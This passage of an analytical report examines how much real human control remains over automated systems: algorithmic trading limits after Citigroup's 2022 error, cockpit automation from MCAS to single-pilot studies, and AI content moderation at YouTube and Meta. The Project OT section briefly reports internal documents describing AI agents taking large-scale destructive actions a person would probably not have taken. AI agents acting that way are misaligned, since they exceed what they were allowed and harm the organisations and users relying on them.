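6. **09:07.** The trader noticed a strange figure on a separate risk screen, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10.

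By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the mistake cost Citigroup $48 million.

Automation bias seems to explain only part of the trader's behaviour. The trader did check the order, but the system displayed a wrong figure that happened to look right. The later click on a window showing $196 billion is harder to excuse. Someone who has overridden hundreds of harmless warnings has little reason to expect the next one to matter, and Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that traders may have learned to click through the warnings because of how they were designed.

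People elsewhere in the firm did worse. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the team covering for it passed on none of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The covering team saw the market falling and called other trading desks to find out why. A third team used software that had filtered out most of the alerts, and the team's email about the problem arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

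Automatic limits stopped about 94% of the mistaken order by value, and the algorithm's slow schedule kept most of the rest off the market long enough for a person to act. The trader then stopped about $25 billion of orders that no control had suspended. A person on the loop was therefore still useful, provided that automatic controls had first made the problem smaller and slower.

Two kinds of control produced these very different results: soft blocks, which are warnings that a trader can override, and hard blocks, which are automatic limits that a trader cannot override. Of the 711 warnings, 65 came from hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the financial soundness of large British banks and investment firms. Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of an order. The equivalent desk in New York had had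 one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that such a block would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added a $4 billion limit in London 11 days after the incident.

The Prudential Regulation Authority had also repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls. The two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million. Citigroup's managers presumably did not want their traders to be able to sell $444 billion of shares by accident, but they still had not copied a limit that colleagues had used for nine years.

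### Limits instead of approvals

The anonymous expert who told Pew that humans were not in control of Wall Street was largely right about individual trades. People now control trading mostly before it starts, by deciding what a program may do and what will stop it. They limit the price, size and number of orders. They can also use a kill switch to cancel a firm's outstanding orders at once, and exchanges use circuit breakers to pause all trading in a share.

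In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the clearest recent account of what regulators expect. It followed a review that began after the May 2022 crash. Although the briefing is not binding, much of it explains binding rules.

ESMA says that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception. Some firms still require a trader to approve orders before they go to an exchange. According to ESMA, the rules on algorithmic trading still apply if a computer chose an order's timing, price or quantity, so the firm must install automatic limits even with a human in the loop.

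These firms must have hard blocks. Traders should not be able to override one, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit thoroughly and involves its risk and compliance staff in any change. Traders also should not be able to get round a block by splitting a large order into small ones. Limits must apply both to the whole order and to its parts, with a running total to catch a program that keeps trading after an order is complete, a check that Knight's old function had lost.

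ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks as well, and suggests that overriding one should take some work, such as retyping the order details. This sensibly applies the finding that people let more errors through when correcting them takes effort. At Citigroup, the trader could override hundreds of warnings with one click. Having to retype the order would have made the trader look at the quantity again, although someone who retypes orders all day may start doing that without thinking too.

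The trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff who don't answer to that trader must both watch trading as it happens. The head of the trading desk doesn't count as independent. Repeated soft blocks should alert these monitors, who may cancel orders, switch off an algorithm or use the kill switch.

The rules also make a firm fully responsible for any trading algorithm it buys, and the firm must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. Senior managers must approve a yearly assessment of the firm's systems. This puts responsibility on people who can change the controls, as well as on the trader who clicks "OK".

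These duties suggest that people can keep real control over an automated system without approving each action, but regulators had to require much of that control. Knight and Citigroup were free to install better limits and had strong financial reasons to do so, yet Knight did not comply with an existing rule, and Citigroup acted in London only after the crash.

It is also hard to know how well the current limits work. ESMA expects firms to count how often their limits stop an order and to use those counts when revising the limits. But a limit might rarely stop an order because traders are careful or because it is too loose, as Citigroup's $2 billion limit on the value of each stock in an order turned out to be. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how many mistaken orders got through.

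AI makes it harder to set the limits. ESMA reports that some firms use it to decide what to trade, and that conventional algorithms then often act on its signals with no human intervention. Neither of the main sets of EU rules on algorithmic trading mentions AI specifically, but ESMA says that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, says that many AI tools may not be explainable in this way. ESMA also says that firms should consider retesting a system after retraining it, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

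The EU's AI Act does not treat AI trading as high-risk, so the human oversight duties in Article 14 don't apply to it. The EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year, but for now the main safeguards are limits on the price, size and number of orders. These would catch another $444 billion mistake, but an AI system that bought the wrong shares in reasonable quantities could stay within all of them.

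## Airline cockpits: where people stayed and what they gave up

Computers have done most of the flying on airliners for decades, yet two pilots still sit in the cockpit and can switch the autopilot off. This makes air travel the strongest civilian case for the claim that the wish for control will keep humans in charge. But the cockpit used to hold a third crew member, and in 2018 and 2019 two airliners crashed after a system that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual pushed the planes' noses down.

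### What the crew still decides

An autopilot moves the controls to hold a chosen height, direction and speed. It usually takes these targets from another computer, the flight management system, which stores the route, estimates fuel use and works out when the aircraft should climb, turn and descend. The autopilot can also land the aircraft at airports with the right equipment. Pilots still fly the take-off by hand.

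The crew enters and checks the route before departure. In the air, the pilots answer air traffic control, steer round storms, deal with faults and decide whether to divert to another airport or abandon a landing. They are in the loop for these decisions, but mostly on the loop for moving the controls, where they supervise the automation. The anonymous expert who told Pew that humans were not in control of cockpits was right only about moving the controls.

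In 2015 the New York Times article *Planes Without Pilots* reported a survey in which Boeing 777 pilots said they flew by hand for about seven minutes of a typical flight. Airbus pilots reported half that. On a ten-hour flight, seven minutes is just over 1% of the time. These figures are more than ten years old and are the pilots' own estimates.

### How the flight engineer disappeared

Until the 1980s, most large airliners also carried a flight engineer, who sat at a panel behind the pilots and managed the fuel, engines, electrical power and cabin pressure. US rules required one on any airliner above 80,000 pounds until the mid-1960s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then replaced the weight limit with a test of whether the crew could handle the workload, under which two pilots were enough for smaller jets such as the DC-9 and the Boeing 737.

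The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, wanted three people in the cockpit. Some airlines agreed to put a third pilot on the 737 although the FAA didn't require one. By 1981 manufacturers were preparing a new generation of larger two-pilot jets, and ALPA threatened a national stoppage. The Reagan administration appointed a task force to settle the matter, and the union agreed to accept its findings.

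The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement reported in July 1981 that two pilots could fly the new jets safely and that safety did not justify a third crew member. Boeing had already built some of its new 767s with a flight engineer's station, and converted them for two pilots. Only Ansett, an Australian airline under pressure from its unions, flew the 767 with an engineer. The version of the Boeing 747 that entered service in 1989 had no flight engineer.

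Airlines wanted to remove the flight engineer to save a third salary on every flight. Regulators could agree because engines had become more reliable and computers could monitor the aircraft's systems and show the pilots any fault. As with the insurer's reviewers, the third person still cost as much but could prevent less harm because the machinery had improved.

Nobody in this dispute had to stop wanting control. The captain kept full authority over the flight and could now check the fuel or engines without asking a colleague. Flying has also become much safer since then, so there is little reason to think the change was a mistake. But airlines did remove a person once the regulator allowed it, despite opposition from a strong union. Dubois reports in *With A Focus On Sleep, Europe Advances Toward Single-Pilot Operations* that Airbus, which introduced a two-pilot widebody in the 1980s, has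 since studied flying with one pilot.

### Whether the pilot can overrule the computer

The two largest manufacturers answered this question differently. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers stop the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity or slowing until the wings stall, whatever the pilot does with the stick. These limits are hard blocks, like the ones on a trader's orders. They stop applying only if sensors or computers fail or the crew switches the computers off.

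Boeing's traditional principle is that the pilot has final authority. Its 777 also puts computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, but the pilot can override their limits, much as a trader can override a soft block. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel becomes harder to turn, but a pilot who applies enough force can bank further.

Each side can point to real emergencies. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 mishandled an engine failure and sent the aircraft into a dive. They pulled about five times the force of gravity to recover, roughly twice what an Airbus would have allowed, and landed the damaged aircraft. In 2008 a faulty sensor unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 led its computers to push the nose down twice. The captain pulled back on his stick, at first with no effect, and more than 100 people were injured.

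Airbus and Boeing both have excellent safety records, but they differ in too many other ways to credit either principle for that. Airlines have not insisted that pilots have the final say, since the A320 family has overtaken the 737 as the most delivered airliner in history.

### MCAS on the 737 MAX

Boeing departed from its own principle on the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and these tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push it down again. It worked as follows:

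1. A sensor measured the angle at which the wing met the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.
2. If the angle was too steep while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail for up to about ten seconds, which lowered the nose.
3. The pilot could interrupt it with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds later.
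4. Pulling back on the column stopped other automatic nose-down movements of the tail on the 737. It did not stop MCAS.
5. Two cut-out switches did stop it, but the pilots then had to move the tail with a hand-turned wheel, which was very difficult at high speed.

Pilots did not know any of this, because Boeing had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the FAA had agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

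Boeing had a commercial reason, according to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX. It had told airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training to fly the MAX, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did. As early as 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would require more certification work and training.

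On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, used the cut-out switches and landed. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft without that help. They countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault struck an Ethiopian Airlines flight. By then Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, and the crew used the switches, but the aircraft was going too fast for them to turn the trim wheel. All 157 people on board died.

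The Lion Air pilots were formally in control and had a switch that would have saved them, but they lacked the information to use it in time. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation of MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, within about four seconds. According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

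The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the column. Pilots now read about it in the manual and practise in a simulator. A December 2020 US law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command.

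These changes gave pilots back real control, but they came only after 346 deaths. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, cites the MAX as proof that commercial pressure leads to dangerous decisions in design and certification. The ECA has an interest in making this claim because it uses the case to argue against smaller crews, but the House committee reached much the same view of Boeing.

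### How well pilots can still fly by hand

Bainbridge warned that operators lose the skills they need in an emergency, which implies that pilots who rarely fly by hand will do it badly. The evidence partly supports this. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually removed the automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and move the controls, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. Those who kept their minds on the flight while the automation was on did better.

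A larger study found that the physical skill fades too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did, which suggests that regular manual flying could restore the skill.

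An FAA working group examined accident reports, pilots' own incident reports and observations of more than 9,000 flights for its 2013 report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*. The group found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation and hesitate to step in, and that some handle the aircraft poorly when they do. It also found that pilots frequently deal with faults and unexpected events before these become dangerous, and that the aviation system depends on their doing so. This suggests that people who monitor a machine may help prevent accidents even if they do little for hours.

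The working group wanted airlines to give pilots more practice, and the FAA repeated that advice in 2022. The advice isn't binding, and an airline that follows it must fly slightly less efficiently or pay for more simulator time. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no adequate way to check pilots' manual skills or their ability to monitor automation.

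Air France flight 447 shows how these weaknesses can combine. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice blocked its speed sensors. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot switched off and the computers stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall. One co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled.

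Lowering the nose would probably have saved the aircraft. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but France's air accident investigators (2012) concluded that the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft became so slow that the computers treated their readings as invalid and stopped the warning. When the co-pilot did lower the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, as if he had done the wrong thing. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off, and the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

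The co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The crash also suggests that a second pilot is not always an effective check. The two Airbus sticks are not linked, so neither man could feel what the other was doing, and the one who was not flying failed to correct his colleague in time.

### Testing flight with one pilot

According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault, a French manufacturer, applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for approval to have one pilot at the controls for part of a flight. EASA commissioned a study of two concepts. Under extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots would be at the controls for takeoff and landing, but one could sleep elsewhere on the aircraft during the cruise. Under single-pilot operations, a later possibility, the aircraft would have only one pilot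 for the whole flight.

Airlines already come close to the first concept. On very long flights, they carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns while two pilots always remain at the controls. European guidance also allows a pilot on a two-person crew to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The simulated flights in the study left a pilot alone for 150 minutes.

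*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a €930,000 study led by Dutch and German aerospace research centres. The team reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. They compared the results with normal two-pilot flight.

If the only pilot in the cockpit becomes incapacitated, a device or someone outside the cockpit has to detect it. In a 1971 simulator study, fellow pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no device that could match a second pilot, who can see someone sweating or making odd decisions and ask what is wrong. A camera can track closing eyelids, but may work poorly with sunglasses or in dim light. A system that detects strange commands won't help much during cruise, when a healthy pilot may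 give no commands for long periods. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that could be too late, and cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

Four-fifths of the crews in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue during the solo period. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Manufacturers present solo periods partly as a way to give pilots more rest, but the sleeping pilot's rest may come at the expense of the one who stays awake alone. The study could not establish whether crews would be better rested overall.

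The earlier research found that people think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. Pilots are also poor judges of whether they have recovered. In the A350 experiment, most pilots found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery time and considered it unrealistic for a captain to stand aside in an emergency. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

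Pilots constantly cross-check each other's actions. In a simulated medical emergency, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back. Computers could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace a second pilot's check on decisions in general.

Healthy pilots also go to the toilet about every two hours on average, which is shorter than the solo period, and no software could solve that problem.

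Some results favoured the manufacturers. Solo pilots rated their workload as comfortable in the A320 experiment. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one of them had been resting, although the resting pilot was awake and back in the cockpit before the fire started. The researchers also saw no effect of recent sleep on performance, but they tested few pilots and could easily have missed one.

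Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equal level of safety for solo flight "can currently not be demonstrated". This is weaker than finding that solo flight is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several systems under development, so nobody could test whether those systems would work. EASA stresses that the conclusion uses current cockpits as its reference.

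The companion report on flying alone from take-off to landing, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), is more pessimistic. It cites US accident data from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights a pilot became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and similar flights it happened 32 times, and 32 people died, all of them on flights with one pilot.

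If the only pilot became incapacitated near the ground, an automatic system would have to detect this almost at once and land the aircraft. An airliner would therefore be safe with one pilot only if it could also fly without one. The pilot would mostly monitor the system, but might have to make an unforeseen decision after hours of inactivity. A second pilot on the ground could help, but would save no labour if assigned to a single flight throughout. A ground pilot who watched several flights might be just as bored as the pilot on board.

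### What manufacturers and unions stand to gain

Airbus says that new technology would let pilots divide their cockpit time better during the cruise. It also has a commercial interest, because airlines might pay more for an aircraft that needs fewer pilots on long flights. EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*, a leaflet about the study, says that European manufacturers were confident they could reach the required level of safety. An industry source told Reuters that an A350 for solo cruising would have extra automatic protection against threats such as fire and engine failure, in an article carried by Aviación al Día as *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* (2023).

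Airlines have shown mixed interest in smaller crews. The same article reported that Cathay Pacific had discussed them with manufacturers, but that Air France's chief executive said single-pilot flying was not a priority.

Pilots' unions began a campaign called "Safety Starts with 2" in 2023. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a 2025 paper by the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), argues that the real purpose of such operations is to get more work from pilots and cut labour costs. It also points out that junior pilots learn by flying beside experienced ones. On fatigue, a lawyer for ALPA quoted by Francis (2025) in *RCO Update* said other countries should have better rest rules, "not fewer pilots".

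Whether the change would save money depends on the limits on how long crews may work. Rutten and colleagues expected little financial benefit because they assumed that regulators would not relax those limits, in which case an airline could still need a third pilot on its longest flights. If regulators do relax them, the unions are probably right about the saving.

In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the campaign, which brought in cabin crew, ground staff, controllers and engineers. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* presents this as a fight for passengers' safety. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* also acknowledges the members' own interest, warning of cuts that start in the cockpit and spread to "the cabin, the ramp, the tower". Pilots would lose jobs if crews shrank, so their unions' safety claims need independent support.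 The EASA study mostly provides that support on incapacitation, fatigue and cross-checking.

### What kept the second pilot

According to EASA, EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Airlines can't legally drop the second pilot, so their use of two pilots is weak evidence of how much they value control.

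Where rules allow one pilot, some operators use one. EU rules allow it on turboprops with up to nine passenger seats. In the United States, exemptions let pilots fly some Cessna Citation business jets alone until September 2026. The FAA then withdrew the exemptions, citing safety and "widespread noncompliance" with their conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later, the head of the FAA supported looking for another way to allow such flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

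The wish for control may explain why manufacturers want to keep one pilot on airliners, but it doesn't explain why there are two, since Airbus and Dassault asked to leave one pilot alone in the cockpit for hours.

ALPA gives the unions much of the credit. Its president said in 2025 that there had been talk of an A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026, but that the push had stalled after sustained campaigning. The unions have political weight. Francis reports that 190 members of the US House and 35 senators signed letters supporting the two-pilot standard, and that ALPA secured wording against spending federal money on reducing airline crews.

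EASA, by contrast, says the study confirmed what it had always held, that cockpits would have to change first. It had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 in January 2025 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*), five months before the date of the final study. Union pressure, early results and unfinished technology could each have contributed to the delay. The history of the flight engineer suggests that union pressure alone would not be enough, since ALPA fought for that job too and lost once an official inquiry found that flying with two pilots was safe.

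That crashes are public probably matters more, because it helps explain the rules. Rutten and colleagues say that a main reason for requiring two pilots on large aircraft is how many people would die in an accident. Investigators publish what went wrong, and everyone can see whose aircraft it was. The MAX crashes cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Passengers also care who is flying. In a poll commissioned by ALPA, a pilots' union, 73% said they would never feel comfortable without two pilots in the cockpit. The union had an interest in that answer, but airlines would be reluctant to test it.

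The second pilot is also a safeguard against the first. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. In 2024 a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet, and the autopilot alone flew the aircraft for about ten minutes. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) cites both cases and again recommends, but does not require, that two authorised people stay in the cockpit at all times, though the second may be cabin crew.

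The rules require a second pilot only until someone shows that a smaller crew is equally safe. The FAA's workload test set the same kind of condition for keeping the flight engineer. EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness, and to prove it first on flights with two pilots. If the technology works, those flights would provide evidence for reducing the crew to one.

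## Content moderation: volume and cost

When a social media company wrongly removes a post, often only the person who wrote it notices, whereas a plane crash makes the news. Moderators, who enforce a platform's rules on what people may post, also face far more material than they could read. Companies have used software for part of this work for years, and since 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has been replacing many of the people who did the rest.

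### From automatic flag to appeal

The help pages of YouTube describe the usual path of a video:

1. Software trained on earlier human decisions scans the video for signs that it breaks a rule.
2. If the software is highly confident that it does, it may remove the video by itself.
3. If the software is less sure, it flags the video to a trained reviewer. The reviewer can remove it, restrict it to adults or leave it up, for example because it has educational value.
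4. YouTube emails the uploader to explain the decision.
5. If the uploader appeals, a person reviews the case.

A human is in the loop for the appeal at the third step but not for the removal at the second, so human review can only reverse a removal after it happens. If the software doesn't flag a video, a reviewer probably won't look at it unless a viewer complains.

YouTube says that users upload hundreds of hours of video every minute. Even at 200 hours a minute, the lowest figure that fits this description, watching everything once would take 288,000 hours a day. That is 36,000 eight-hour shifts, or about 50,000 full-time staff to cover weekends as well. In 2020 YouTube had roughly 10,000 reviewers. Facebook posts take less time to judge, but there are more of them. Spending ten seconds on each of a billion posts would take about 350,000 eight-hour shifts.

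A very rich company could perhaps hire 50,000 people, so volume alone doesn't make full review impossible. But nearly all of those people would spend their days watching harmless videos while uploaders waited for permission to publish. Having software choose what the reviewers see is much cheaper, as it is for the insurer that reviews only its unusual claims. A platform therefore has to decide how many of the flagged posts still go to a person.

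### YouTube's switch to machines in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube began sending many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company then chose to let software remove many more videos without review, knowing that some of them broke no rule. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have kept decisions accurate but left more harmful videos online.

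The table compares the quarter before the switch, the first full quarter after it and a quarter two years later. The 2020 removal figures come from the news site Tubefilter, the 2020 appeal figures from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* (2020), and the later figures from Google (2022).

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 | July to September 2022 |
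|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 271,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 | about 29,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% | 11% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Half of the people who appealed in the second quarter of 2020 got their videos back. The error rate for all removals may be lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But it is probably well above the 1.4% of removals that YouTube reversed, because fewer than 3% were appealed. YouTube had also stopped giving most uploaders a "strike", a mark against their account, when software removed a video without human review. This spared them a penalty they might not deserve, but gave them less reason to appeal.

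The figures also reflect both the software's accuracy and YouTube's choice to remove too much. Suppose the software estimates a 95% chance that each video in one group breaks the rules and a 60% chance for each video in another. If its estimates are right, removing only the first group produces 5 mistakes per 100 videos. Removing the second group too adds 40 mistakes per 100 videos in that group, although the software hasn't changed. YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy for child safety and violent extremism, where removals more than tripled.

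The episode does show how much the reviewers contributed. According to YouTube, they cleared millions of software-flagged videos in a normal quarter. By September 2020 the company was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines couldn't be as precise as people and that trained reviewers made the more nuanced decisions, especially about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation.

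This supports the reassurance, because as far as we know no law forced YouTube to bring its reviewers back, and doing without them would have saved money. But Mohan's reason was that people made better decisions than the software of 2020, and that reason weakens as the software improves.

### Meta's product reviews

Meta's automation began with risk reviews of new features and algorithm changes. Before each launch or change, staff known as risk assessors used to consider whether it might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread false information. No change could reach users without their approval, so they were in the decision loop.

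NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported in 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. The team building a product would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, which would list the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team itself would then confirm that it had done so. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

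Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would audit the results. The documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that the company judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch things, and that most people on those teams are not privacy experts. He agreed the reviews could be streamlined, but expected their quality to suffer if Meta pushed automation too far.

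The old system delayed harmless updates along with risky ones, which critics of the change tend to overlook. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that AI could remove duplicated work. NPR named competition from TikTok, OpenAI and others as one reason the company was in a hurry. A company under that pressure may see a careful reviewer mainly as a delay, even if its managers want to know about the risks.

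The law seems to have protected some of the human reviewers. Meta announced internally that decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with its European headquarters in Ireland. NPR linked this to the EU's stricter rules for platforms.

### The replacement of Meta's moderators

According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), Meta has used AI for years to find spam and abuse, and has paid people at outside companies such as Accenture to review posts. In 2025 it began using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to clear posts that were very unlikely to break its rules, which left reviewers more time for doubtful posts.

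In March 2026 Meta went further, announcing that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside companies (Meta, 2026). It promised to introduce each system only after that system had consistently done better than existing methods. In early tests, the AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It could also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

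In the announcement, Meta also promised that "people will remain at the center of our approach". It said that experts would design, train and evaluate the systems, and that people would keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. It made no such promise about ordinary posts, so it could keep its promises while removing people from almost all moderation decisions.

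In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta had already replaced about half of its requests for human review with language models. Meta planned to raise this share to over 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Accounts differ on when it reached half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025, while heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) says only that it had happened by June 2026. Social Media Today's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) presents it as the current level. A 2026 date fits better with Meta's statement in March 2026 that it was still testing its advanced systems, but Meta may have started earlier with simpler cases. Either way, the change was moving much faster than "the next few years" suggested.

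The two sides also disagree about the motive. The Financial Times's informants said Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year and wanted the money for its investments in AI. Meta denied this and said the purpose was better moderation. Social Media Today suggests that Meta also hopes to sell AI to other companies and needs to show that AI can replace staff in its own business. These motives are compatible, since a company can want a system both because it is cheaper and because it is more accurate.

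According to Meta, its language models make 13% fewer mistakes on average than people when enforcing the rules, and find 10% more real violations. This is a modest improvement in accuracy, with a very large reduction in human work. On these averages, Meta no longer has Mohan's reason for keeping reviewers.

### The plan that staff helped to stop

Meta also considered replacing many of its own employees. A Reuters investigation, carried by bdnews24 as *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), describes a plan called Project OT (Organisation Transformation), which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his senior colleagues drew up in January 2026. AI agents would do much of the daily work, and smaller groups of people would oversee them. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, with rounds of layoffs in May and November.

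Hours before Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May, Zuckerberg called off the planning for November. Employees were in open revolt by then, and some investors were asking what the company had gained from its spending on AI.

The technology had also disappointed. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, reports that changes to Meta's internal code rose by 220% in a year, but new or updated features reaching users rose by only 36%. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%, and staff spent 70% more time fixing such problems. Internal documents described AI agents taking large-scale destructive actions that a person would probably not have taken.

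Meta told Reuters that the project was a scenario-planning exercise and that the company had moved thousands of employees to new teams working on AI, according to Outlook Business.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that careless automation is bad for business fits this retreat fairly well. Meta's leaders saw the damage from the mistakes in their own data and changed course within months. But nothing in the account suggests they had been unwilling to hand work to machines. They made the plan themselves, and staff resistance and poor results stopped it.

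The retreat also did not protect the moderators' jobs, since the report of the plan to automate up to 90% of some reviews came a month later. One likely reason is that many moderators work for contractors. Meta's employees could embarrass its leaders on its internal network, where they answered executives' posts with pictures of elephants to hint at the layoffs nobody would discuss. A contractor's staff have less influence because Meta can let the contract end. Another likely reason is that AI was working better in moderation than in the rest of the company.

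### What Meta employees reported in November 2026

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises what Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026. They said the change had gone badly and described "skeleton teams", some about half their former size. They said the AI often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that broke no rule. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Another said even people who knew someone at Meta now struggled to get a complicated mistake corrected.

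Meta replied that users can still appeal and repeated its figures of 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found. The employees and the company could both be right, because an average can improve while results in some languages get worse. Users can also be worse off if mistakes become rarer but harder to correct. Suppose human reviewers wrongly remove 100 posts and appeals restore 50 of them, leaving 50 mistakes. If AI wrongly removes 87 posts and appeals restore only 30, 57 mistakes remain.

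A few employees speaking anonymously can't show how common these problems are, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs may judge the new system harshly. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) provides a little outside evidence. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the group can count only the cases it hears about, so part of the rise may come from increased reporting. The figures also don't show whether AI or a person made each decision, or how many of the accounts had broken a rule.

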